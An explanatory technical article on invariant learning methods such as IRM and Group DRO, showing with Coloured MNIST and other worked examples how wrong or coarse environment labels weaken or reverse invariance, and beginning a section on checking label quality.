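# Wrong environment labels in invariant learning: how they undermine invariance, how to check and repair them, and when the result can be trusted

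## Invariant learning and the environment labels it depends on

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for building predictors that keep working when the data change. The training data are divided into *environments* (often called domains), such as the scans from one hospital or the photographs from one camera. Each environment has its own distribution of inputs and *outcomes*, the quantities the model has to predict. An invariant learning method compares the environments and keeps only the relationships between inputs and outcomes that hold in all of them. To do this, it needs an *environment label* on every training example, recording which environment the example belongs to. Together, the labels define a *partition* of the training data, and a different partition of the same data can lead to a different predictor.

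### Spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the problem with a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the outcome in training, but its relation to the outcome changes between environments. The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the outcome stays the same in every environment of interest.

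In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a real commercial image tagger missed cows on beaches. They then measured the effect of unfamiliar locations using camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras fixed in one spot. Their classifier, trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, got 20.83% of new images wrong at those locations and 41.08% wrong at nine others in the same region with the same kinds of animals. Background probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because when they cropped the images to the animal, error rates fell at both sets of locations but still more than doubled from familiar to new ones, from 8.14% to 19.56%.

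The problem persists in larger models. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on objects from 33 classes, each placed against 20 synthetic backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, with some classes losing more than 50 points and others almost nothing. But a drop in accuracy in a new setting does not show which feature caused it. On an earlier animal benchmark, which other researchers had built to expose reliance on backgrounds, the paper could trace only about 7% of CLIP's errors to the background. Most were confusions between similar species.

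### The goal, and why ordinary training misses it

Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its average loss there. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor whose risk stays low even in the worst environment, which means a low value of

$$\max\,\{\, R^e(f) : e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}} \,\}.$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment of interest, including those that nobody has observed. The training data cover only a smaller set, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$.

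Ordinary training ignores the distinction. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) pools all $n$ training examples and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what goes wrong. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Then $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM on an equal pool of the two gives $X_2$ a weight of 15/16 and $X_1$ only 1/16, which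 is the best choice for the pooled data. But suppose a sensor breaks in a new environment and $X_2$ always reads one million. The ERM predictor then forecasts about 940,000 for an outcome that is seldom far outside ±15, while the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ works as well as before.

Why not guard against the worst training environment instead of the average one? This is the idea of *group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks. It divides the training data into labelled groups $g$, each with its own distribution $P_g$, and minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

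$$\min_f \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right].$$

This kind of robust optimization does not help in the example above. The environment with $\sigma^2 = 20$ always has the higher loss, so the worst-case solution is the best fit to that environment. It puts a weight of 20/21 on $X_2$, slightly more than ERM does. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) point out the general problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, which is that such optimization covers only mixtures of the training sources.

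With the right groups, however, the mixtures can include data very different from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues start from a known spurious attribute and form one group for each combination of attribute and outcome. Their Waterbirds dataset has four groups, made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds that mostly match the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. One mixture of the four groups has every bird on the wrong background, so a model that does well on its worst group also does well on that mixture. In their tests, ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group DRO with strong regularization raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. The regularization matters because a network that fits every training example perfectly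 has no loss left in any group, so group DRO has no worst group to improve.

### The invariance condition, IRM and IRMv1

Invariant learning asks for something else: features that mean the same thing everywhere. Let $\Phi$ be a representation, a function (usually a neural network) that turns a raw input $X$ into features. The *invariance condition* is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h, e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h, e']$$

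for every pair of environments $e, e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. With a yes-or-no outcome, both sides are just the probability of a yes. In the regression example $\Phi(X) = X_1$ passes, and any representation that lets $X_2$ through fails. The representations that satisfy the condition for a given set of environments form its *invariance set*. This set may contain useless members. A constant representation, which throws the input away, belongs to it whenever the average outcome is the same in all environments, and so the condition needs a companion that rewards good predictions.

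*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) combines the two. It searches for a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it that solve

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions, while the constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible in each environment separately. For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the best unrestricted classifier is the conditional expectation of $Y$ given the features, so this constraint amounts to the invariance condition.

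Solving the problem directly is hard, since checking the constraint means solving another optimization problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and the classifier $w$ is a dummy, a single number fixed at 1.0 that multiplies the output of $\Phi$. The symbol $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ is the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, evaluated at 1.0. If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$, the gradient in that environment is not zero and the dummy is not optimal there. The squared gradient is the *invariance penalty*, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets its weight relative to accuracy. When $\lambda = 0$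 and the environments are of equal size, the objective reduces to plain ERM.

In the regression example with squared loss, the gradient that the penalty measures is zero in both environments when $\Phi(X) = X_1$. When $\Phi(X) = c X_2$ for a nonzero constant $c$, the gradient is zero at $c = 20/21$ in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and at $c = 40/41$ in the other. No nonzero $c$ satisfies both, so a predictor built on $X_2$ alone always incurs a penalty, but only because the labels separate the two environments. The gap between 20/21 and 40/41 is small, which suggests how faint the signal can be. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the penalty can fail to exclude spurious features even with correct labels.

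### Origins in causal inference

The idea came from statistics, where *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) introduced a method for finding the direct causes of a variable $Y$. The method, invariant causal prediction, relies on the known property of causal models that the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes does not change if an experimenter interferes with any variables other than $Y$. To find those causes, it tests each subset of the measured variables to see whether the distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same in all environments. It then keeps the variables that appear in every subset that passes. In an application to yeast genes, the activity of one gene varied more in experiments that knocked out other genes than in observational data. The difference was no longer significant given the activity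 of a second gene, which made the second gene a plausible cause.

In this method, an environment can be any block of data, and the analyst doesn't need to know which variables an intervention affected. Peters and colleagues show that their confidence statements stay correct even when the grouping is misspecified, provided the mechanism behind $Y$ is the same in every block. But a poor grouping can reduce the number of causes the method finds. If all the blocks are alike, every subset of predictors typically passes the invariance test, including the empty set, so the method identifies no causes.

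IRM gives up this safety so that it can be applied to data such as images. Invariant causal prediction needs measured variables that could plausibly be causes, and the number of subsets to search doubles with each added variable. An image contains only pixels, and no single pixel is a plausible cause of the label. IRM replaces the search over subsets with a representation that a network can learn by gradient descent. But it always returns a predictor, and it has no test that would return an empty answer when the environments carry no information. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) continues research on the underlying assumption by treating the case where the process that generates the outcome itself varies, so that only part of the relationship is invariant.

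### Coloured MNIST

Most work on invariant learning refers to the same synthetic dataset, which Arjovsky and colleagues built in four steps from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a preliminary class: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this class with probability 0.25. The result is the outcome $Y$.
3. Copy $Y$ into a colour code, flipping it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
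4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour therefore agrees with the outcome 80% and 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time at test. The shape of the digit agrees with it 75% of the time everywhere. Since the two kinds of flip are independent, the share of images in each category follows by multiplication:

| Which feature agrees with the outcome | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Both pooled equally | Test |
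|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 60% | 67.5% | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Shape only | 15% | 7.5% | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Colour only | 20% | 22.5% | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, write the pooled data in this form, as two binary features and an outcome.

The flip in step 2 sets a ceiling of 75% for any predictor based on shape. A perfect reader of digits recovers the preliminary class without error, but the outcome differs from that class in a quarter of the images, and nothing in the shape reveals which quarter. Colour does better in training. Where the two features disagree, the pooled data favour colour by 21.25 to 11.25, so the most accurate rule follows colour alone and scores 85%. At test the same rule scores 10%. (Actual networks land near these limits: Arjovsky and colleagues measured test accuracies of 17.1% for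 ERM and 66.9% for IRM.)

Shape satisfies the invariance condition here because it matches the outcome 75% of the time in both training environments. Colour violates the condition because it matches the outcome 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. A representation that uses both features also violates it, because among images where shape and colour disagree, colour is right 57% of the time in the first environment and 75% in the second.

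### Where environment labels come from

Outside such constructions, environment labels are usually by-products of data collection. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten real datasets assembled with experts from each field, illustrates the range of these labels.

| Task | Environment | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | camera | 323 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | hospital | 5 |
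| Genetic perturbations in cell images | experimental batch | 51 |
| Land use in satellite images | year and region | 16 × 5 |
| Toxicity of online comments | demographic group mentioned | 16 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | reviewer | 2,586 |
| Code completion | software repository | 8,421 |

Other datasets define environments by the source or style of the images. PACS, for example, tests whether a model trained on cartoons and other stylised pictures works on photographs. Human annotators also supply labels, for example by recording the background of each picture, and AI models have done so since at least 2026. In *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026), vision-language models, which take in both images and text, provided the environment labels for IRM and Group DRO. In the same experiments, corrupting the labels at a rate of 50% lowered the worst-group accuracy of five label-dependent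 methods by between 3.6 and 18.6 points compared with correct labels.

Datasets often have plenty of metadata but no environment labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, note that a medical image may come with a device number, a hospital and a department, but that it is unclear how to turn these into environments. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, are more pessimistic, writing that explicit labels are rare in medical imaging datasets and that the metadata in clinical datasets is often unreliable or irrelevant.

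None of these sources was designed for the comparison that invariant learning makes. Arjovsky and colleagues require that spurious relationships differ between environments and that the invariant relationship stay the same. A random split fails the first requirement because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can make the environments diverse but destroy the invariance. Even routine data preparation can remove useful information. When the makers of MNIST shuffled digits from different writers together, they discarded the information about what is stable across writers.

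A hospital label records where a patient went. Two hospitals with the same scanner and staining procedure may share every spurious relationship, so comparing them doesn't help the model detect any. Two others may differ in how their pathologists define a tumour. The relation between tissue and outcome then changes too, and the penalty works against a feature the model should keep. Koh and colleagues selected their datasets carefully, requiring among other things that accuracy drop between training and test environments. Such a drop shows that the environments differ in some way that matters for prediction, but not whether backgrounds, outcomes or something else caused it. These causes mix easily in camera-trap data, where Beery and colleagues found that each location has its own distribution of species. A blurred shape at dusk may most likely be a coyote at one camera and a bobcat at another,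 so even the animal's outline, which most people would call invariant, can break the invariance condition when the camera is the environment.

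## What each kind of labelling error does to the learned predictor

Wrong environment labels can hide a spurious feature's instability, so that training keeps the feature, or make an invariant feature look unstable, so that training discards it. Which happens depends mostly on whether the errors are related to the outcome.

### Two requirements for a partition

Lin and colleagues use *conditional entropy* to state what a partition must do. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. With cross-entropy loss, it is also the lowest average loss that any predictor based on $X$ can reach. Entropy is measured here in nats, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

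Let $E$ be the environment label, $X_v$ the invariant features and $X_s^k$ the $k$-th spurious feature. For a given partition, the requirements are:

- **Preservation:** $H(Y \mid X_v, E) = H(Y \mid X_v)$.
- **Exposure:** $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, E) \ge C$ for every $k$ and some constant $C > 0$.

Preservation means that the environment label tells you nothing more about the outcome if you already know the invariant features. Exposure means that the label does help if all you know is a spurious feature. (Lin and colleagues let an algorithm build the partition from side information such as time or place. In their version, preservation must hold for every partition the algorithm could build, while each spurious feature needs only one partition that exposes it.)

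Coloured MNIST with correct labels meets both requirements. Shape leaves 0.562 nats of uncertainty about the outcome, with or without the environment label. Colour leaves 0.423 nats without the label and 0.413 with it. The constant $C$ is therefore only about 0.010 nats, and this small difference is the only signal about colour on its own that an invariant learner can use.

Lin and colleagues then show how failing either requirement affects a learner that selects a subset of features by minimising its loss plus $\lambda$ times an invariance penalty. For a feature set $\Phi$, the penalty is $H(Y \mid \Phi) - H(Y \mid \Phi, E)$, the amount by which fitting a separate classifier in each environment would reduce the loss. If both requirements hold and $\lambda$ lies in a suitable range, the learner selects exactly the invariant features. If preservation fails, the invariant features incur a penalty.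 By Proposition 1, some other selection then has a lower total of loss and weighted penalty, so the learner loses invariant features. If exposure fails for a spurious feature, adding it to the invariant features lowers the loss without increasing the penalty, so the learner selects a set that includes it (Proposition 2).

These results assume that every feature adds information about the outcome, and that the penalty on a spurious feature does not vanish when the learner adds another feature to it. The second assumption can fail, as a later example shows. Lin and colleagues extend the positive result to linear mixtures of features, but have no guarantee for general neural networks.

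*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter version of exposure. If any function of the spurious features, not just a single feature, has the same relation to the outcome in every group, it must be useless for prediction. If such a function does help prediction, the best invariant predictor combines it with the true features and fails when the function's relation to the outcome shifts.

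### Random swaps

Suppose a clerical error swaps a fraction $r$ of the environment labels between the two training environments of Coloured MNIST, regardless of what the images show. In the data labelled as environment 1, colour then agrees with the outcome 80% of the time for a share $1-r$ of the images and 90% of the time for the remaining share $r$. The overall agreement rates become $0.8 + 0.1r$ in environment 1 and $0.9 - 0.1r$ in environment 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to $0.10(1-2r)$. Shape still agrees with the outcome 75% of the time in both environments. Random swaps therefore weaken exposure but leave preservation intact.

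How much does that matter to IRMv1? One way to find out is to compare two fixed predictors. The shape predictor outputs log-odds of $\pm\ln 3$, which is right for a feature that is correct 75% of the time. The colour predictor that is optimal on the pooled data outputs $\pm a$, where $a = \ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.735$. In an environment where colour agrees with the outcome with probability $q$, the loss of the colour predictor multiplied by the dummy classifier $w$ is

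$$R(w) = q \ln(1 + e^{-wa}) + (1-q)\ln(1 + e^{wa}).$$

Its derivative at $w = 1$ is $a(0.85 - q)$. Putting in the two agreement rates gives $\pm 0.05(1-2r)a$, and the average squared gradient is

$$0.0025\,a^2(1-2r)^2 \approx 0.0075(1-2r)^2.$$

The shape predictor has zero gradient in both environments for every $r$. Its loss is 0.562 nats, about 0.14 higher than the colour predictor's 0.423. Shape therefore has the lower penalised loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.14 / [0.0075(1-2r)^2]$, which is about $18.6/(1-2r)^2$ when computed from unrounded values.

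| Swap rate $r$ | Colour agreement in the two environments | Penalty on colour | $\lambda$ at which shape beats colour | $\lambda$ at which shape beats shape and colour combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% and 90% | 0.0075 | 19 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 82% and 88% | 0.0027 | 52 | 173 |
| 0.4 | 84% and 86% | 0.0003 | 464 | about 1,560 |
| 0.5 | 85% and 85% | 0 | never | never |

The comparison with colour alone is too optimistic. The predictor in the last column, which adds the log-odds from both features, is harder to beat because its loss is only 0.354 nats and its penalty is about $0.0033(1-2r)^2$. A network in training is also not limited to these three predictors. For any finite $\lambda$, the best predictor relies on colour at least slightly, though less as $\lambda$ increases. This is because a small step from the shape predictor towards colour lowers the loss in proportion to the step,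 while the penalty, being a square, grows only with the square of the step.

With infinite training data, a large enough $\lambda$ would make up for any swap rate below one half. With finite data, the learner also has to distinguish a small gradient from sampling noise. With 1,000 examples per environment, the standard error of the colour gradient is about 0.02. The true gradient is 0.087 with correct labels, 0.052 at $r = 0.2$ and 0.017 at $r = 0.4$, where it is only about as large as the standard error. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio at $r = 0.4$ would take about 25 times as much data.

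Simulations by Lin and colleagues suggest that a smaller gap lowers IRM's accuracy. They trained IRM with correct labels on two environments where the invariant feature agreed with the outcome 90% of the time. The spurious feature agreed 99.9% of the time in one environment and 70%, 80% or 90% in the other. As the gap narrowed, IRM's accuracy in the worst test environment fell from 85.5% to 83.3% and then 76.5%. The gap doesn't explain all of this drop, because the spurious feature also became a better predictor overall, so relying on it reduced training error more.

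### Merged environments

Labels can be too coarse even when every example is labelled correctly. A hospital label, for instance, may cover two scanners. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the task of telling cats from dogs in photographs. Each photograph shows an animal, a background (water or grass) and the photographer's signature, Irma or Eric.

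| Environment | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | water, Irma | grass, Eric |
| $e_2$ | grass, Eric | water, Irma |
| $e_3$ | water, Eric | grass, Irma |
| $e_4$ | grass, Irma | water, Eric |
| $e_5$ | 90% from $e_1$, 10% from $e_2$ | same mixture |
| $e_6$ | 90% from $e_3$, 10% from $e_4$ | same mixture |

The learner is given only $e_5$ and $e_6$, and we assume equal numbers of cats and dogs. In $e_5$, 90% of the photographs signed by Irma show cats, compared with 10% in $e_6$, which reveals that the signature is spurious. Of the photographs with water, 90% show cats in both environments, so the background looks stable even though it predicts the wrong animal in every photograph from $e_2$ and $e_4$. Splitting $e_5$ back into $e_1$ and $e_2$ would reveal the problem, because every photograph with water shows a cat in $e_1$ and none does in $e_2$.

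In terms of invariance sets, the general result of Liu and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}.$$

A representation that is invariant across all environments is also invariant across any subset of them. The reverse does not hold, so a representation can be invariant across the training environments but not across others. If $P(Y \mid \Phi)$ is the same in two environments, it is the same in any mixture of them, so merging environments never removes a representation from the invariance set but may add some.

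In the example, the animal determines the class completely, so a learner that recognises animals perfectly gains nothing from using the background, even though the background passes the test. Now suppose the animal is hard to see, and its visible shape indicates the right class only 80% of the time, independently of the background. The log-odds are $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for the shape and $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ for the background, so the most accurate predictor that passes the invariance test in $e_5$ and $e_6$ follows the background whenever the two disagree. It scores 90% in those environments and 0% in $e_2$ and $e_4$, while a predictor based on the shape alone would score 80% everywhere.

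Merging environments that are alike does not cause this harm and can even help. Lin and colleagues simulated two pairs of duplicate environments, with the spurious feature agreeing with the outcome 99.9% of the time in one pair and 70% in the other. IRM with all four correct labels reached 82.2% accuracy in the worst test environment. Their method, which infers a partition from side information, merged the duplicates and reached 87.2%. They suspect that the correct partition was less effective because its environments overlapped so heavily.

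### Environments that differ in something irrelevant

Even accurate environment labels can't help a learner identify spurious relationships that are the same in every environment, as when the labels separate two hospitals that share all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph on deep learning theory, lists labels of this kind among the reasons invariant and robust objectives fail, along with having too few environments.

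Lin and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation where each example has a position on a unit square. The invariant feature agrees with the outcome 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature agrees 99.9% of the time in one half of the square and 80% in the other, and only the second coordinate determines which half an example is in. When the method built its environments from the second coordinate, worst-case test accuracy was 77.2%, close to the ceiling of 80%. When it used the first coordinate, which is irrelevant to how reliable the spurious feature is, accuracy fell to 16.8%, about the same as the 16.6% that ERM scored on the same data.

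The maximal invariant predictor is the most informative member of the current invariance set. If it uses a spurious feature, adding an environment in which its relation to the outcome is the same as before will not correct it. The new environment can shrink the set but not enlarge it, and the old maximal predictor stays in the set, so it remains a best choice. Liu and colleagues have a theorem that the set does not change at all, but this is too strong, as their own cats-and-dogs table shows. With $e_5$ and $e_6$ as training environments, the invariance set includes the background alone as well as the animal. Adding $e_1$ leaves the relation between animal and class unchanged, but in $e_1$ water means a cat 100% of the time instead of 90%, so the background alone drops out of the set.

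A partition can also expose one spurious feature and miss another. Chen and colleagues analyse a case with two yes-or-no spurious features, $B_0$ and $B_1$, that are independent of each other given the outcome. $B_0$ is the stronger predictor. Suppose the partition puts the examples where $B_0$ agrees with the outcome in one group and the rest in another, as some methods for inferring environments do. $B_0$ is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so the partition exposes it completely. But given the outcome, $B_1$ is independent of whether $B_0$ was right, so $B_1$ predicts the outcome equally well in both groups. Chen and colleagues prove that the optimal invariant classifier then depends on $B_1$. In practice, a partition could expose a background that varies between cameras but miss a time stamp that is equally misleading at every camera.

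### Labels that depend on the outcome

The errors so far weaken exposure, and at worst they leave the learner with the spurious features that ERM would have used anyway. Environment labels that depend on the outcome break preservation instead. This can easily happen in a real dataset, for example when a specialist hospital receives patients whom other doctors already suspect of having cancer, or when an archive stores confirmed cases separately.

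Take the pooled Coloured MNIST data and send 70% of the positives ($Y=1$) and 30% of the negatives to environment 1, and the rest to environment 2. Assume equal numbers of positives and negatives overall. Let shape = 1 mean that the digit belongs to the class 5 to 9. In the pooled data $P(Y = 1 \mid \text{shape} = 1)$ is 0.75, which means odds of 3 to 1. The split multiplies these odds by 7/3 in environment 1 and by 3/7 in environment 2:

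$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{shape}=1, E=1) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.75}{0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25} = 0.875,$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{shape}=1, E=2) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.25} = 0.5625.$$

Nothing about the digits has changed, yet shape now violates the invariance condition. Colour violates it too, but less, since $P(Y=1 \mid \text{red})$ is 0.93 in one environment and 0.71 in the other. The entropy penalty of Lin and colleagues reflects this:

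| Representation | Loss (nats) | Penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| Shape | 0.562 | 0.062 |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.043 |
| Shape and colour | 0.354 | 0.036 |

In this table, the penalty falls as predictive power rises, because a feature that already predicts the outcome well leaves less for the environment label to add. Colour predicts better than shape and has a lower penalty, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the learner prefer shape, and a larger $\lambda$ only increases colour's advantage. After random swaps, a larger $\lambda$ at least moved the learner towards shape.

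IRMv1 behaves differently here because its dummy classifier can only scale the predictions and has no intercept to absorb the change in the proportion of positives. Shape still agrees with the outcome 75% of the time in each environment and colour 85%, so the penalty is exactly zero for both predictors from the section on random swaps. IRMv1 therefore selects the colour predictor, which has the lower loss. A more flexible penalty would detect the change but penalise the wrong feature.

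Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a criterion that they call *label balance*, which requires each outcome to make up the same share of every group. The reason follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that the group $g$ depends only on the outcome and the spurious features, and that the spurious features are independent of the invariant ones once the outcome is known. Then

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x_v, g)}{P(Y=0 \mid x_v, g)} = \frac{P(x_v \mid Y=1)}{P(x_v \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{P(Y=1 \mid g)}{P(Y=0 \mid g)}.$$

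The first factor on the right is the same in every group, so the odds on the left are constant across groups only if the last factor is too. Chen and colleagues prove that when groups of this kind are unbalanced, every predictor that meets the invariance condition depends on the spurious features.

They also found a severe case in MNLI, a real dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. When they applied the group-inference step of an existing method to it, the ratio of one outcome to the other was 2.87 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. By the formula above, the odds for a pair with the same true content would differ by a factor of about 17 between the groups, compared with 5.4 in the 70/30 split of Coloured MNIST.

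Unequal outcomes do not prove that the environment labels are bad, however. Suppose environment 1 receives 70% of the images with shape = 1 and 30% of those with shape = 0, and environment 2 receives the rest. Positives make up 60% of environment 1 and 40% of environment 2, but $P(Y=1 \mid \text{shape}=1)$ is still 0.75 in both. Shape is a cause of the outcome in this dataset, and changing how common a cause is does not change its effect. Chen and colleagues restore balance in their groups by reweighting the examples to equalise the outcomes. Doing that here would break the invariance by changing the probabilities to 0.67 in environment 1 and 0.82 in environment 2, so you need to know why the proportions differ before deciding whether to reweight.

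Splitting the data into environments by shape neither harms nor helps an invariant learner. Colour alone fails the invariance test, because $P(Y=1 \mid \text{red})$ is 0.89 in one environment and 0.79 in the other. But given shape, the environment label adds no information about $Y$, so shape and colour together pass the test and predict better than shape alone. Lin and colleagues' assumption fails here because the penalty on colour disappears when the learner also uses shape.

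Environment labels can also depend on a consequence of the outcome, such as colour in Coloured MNIST. If 70% of the red images and 30% of the green ones go to environment 1, then $P(Y=1 \mid \text{red})$ is 0.85 in both environments, while $P(Y=1 \mid \text{shape}=1)$ is 0.84 in one and 0.63 in the other. Colour therefore passes the invariance test and shape fails it, the reverse of the correct result. The medical equivalent would be to divide patients by a treatment they received because of their diagnosis.

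Lin and colleagues prove that preservation fails in the extreme case where the label fully reveals the outcome, and when the partition can depend freely on the inputs and outcomes together or on each example's index. They tested two of these risks in the simulation on the unit square. Worst-case accuracy was 26.0% when the environments were built from the inputs $X$ and 58.9% when they were built from $X$ and $Y$, compared with 77.3% for the full position. In both cases the method chose the partition itself by maximising the penalty, so these results reflect a search using bad information rather than the effect of a fixed set of wrong labels.

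They advise using only variables that give no further information about the outcome once the invariant features are known. This excludes consequences of the outcome and direct causes missing from the model's inputs. For example, if smoking raises the risk of a disease but does not appear in the scan, and patients are divided into smokers and non-smokers, the probability of disease for a given scan will differ between the two groups.

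### Which errors void the guarantee of invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction has a safeguard against bad groupings that IRM gave up, and the proof behind it shows exactly which labelling errors it can survive. Let $S^*$ be the set of direct causes of $Y$, and $\hat S$ the set of variables that the method returns. If each test of invariance wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then Peters and colleagues show that

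$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The method returns only the variables common to all the sets that pass, so if $S^*$ passes, the output contains nothing outside $S^*$. The guarantee therefore depends only on the test of the true causes, $S^*$, and a labelling error breaks it only by making $S^*$ fail that test too often.

Random swaps and merging don't do this. When the distribution of $Y$ given its causes is the same in every true environment, it is also the same in every mixture of them. Peters and colleagues say that pooling environments provides more data per environment but makes fewer causes identifiable. They also allow splitting a single dataset by any variable that $Y$ does not influence, directly or indirectly, such as one that precedes it in time. If that variable is irrelevant, the method may return no causes, but it won't return false ones.

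Their simulations included drastic merging. In 100 settings with 1,000 datasets each, they gave the method only two blocks, one of purely observational data and one of data with interventions. The method kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. Merging also does not always reduce the number of causes the method can identify. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear Gaussian models, two blocks are enough to identify all direct causes if the interventions randomly change the noise in every variable except $Y$.

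The guarantee can fail when the split depends on the outcome or its consequences. For a version of their model in which unmeasured variables affect both the inputs and the outcome, Peters and colleagues also assume that the split does not depend on those variables. Coloured MNIST shows how differently IRM and invariant causal prediction respond. Its two features give four sets to test, including the empty set. The table assumes unlimited data and a test that works for yes-or-no features. An ideal IRM keeps the most predictive set that passes, while invariant causal prediction returns only the features shared by all passing sets.

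| Environment labels | Sets that pass | IRM keeps | Invariant causal prediction returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | empty set; shape | shape | nothing |
| Random halves | all four | shape and colour | nothing |
| 70/30 by shape | shape; shape and colour | shape and colour | shape |
| 70/30 by outcome | no set | no valid solution | nothing |
| 70/30 by colour | colour; shape and colour | shape and colour | colour |

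IRM finds the right answer only when the environment labels are correct. Invariant causal prediction gives a wrong answer only when the labels depend on colour. However, it returns nothing even with correct labels, because positives are equally common in both environments and the empty set therefore passes its invariance test. When the labels depend on shape, it finds the cause, while IRM learns nothing useful.

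In the row for the outcome, no set passes, so the method names no causes and therefore no false ones. Peters and colleagues identify the dangerous case as the one where the true causes fail the test and some other set passes. They prove that even then, under further assumptions, the method returns only direct or indirect causes of the outcome. But the proof requires that no variable in the model influence the environment label, and in the last row colour influences it.

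They suggest two safeguards that also apply to other data. In their study of yeast genes, they made no prediction unless at least one set of variables fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. If an analyst suspects interference with the outcome itself in up to $V$ environments, the method can accept a set that is invariant across all but $V$ of them, without knowing which ones are at fault. This keeps the guarantee when a few environments are bad, but it cannot repair a split by colour, which affects every environment.

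## Checking whether the given labels are informative

Most labelling errors leave traces in the data, and looking for them takes far less work than training an invariant predictor only to find that it fails. The checks below need only the training data, the environment labels and an ordinary ERM model. Their order matters because the later ones can miss labels that depend on the outcome.

### Comparing outcome shares

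The first check is to count how common each outcome is in each environment. With 25,000 images per environment and equal numbers of positives and negatives, the difference between two environments' shares of positives has a standard error of about 0.0045, so chance alone rarely produces a difference above 0.009.

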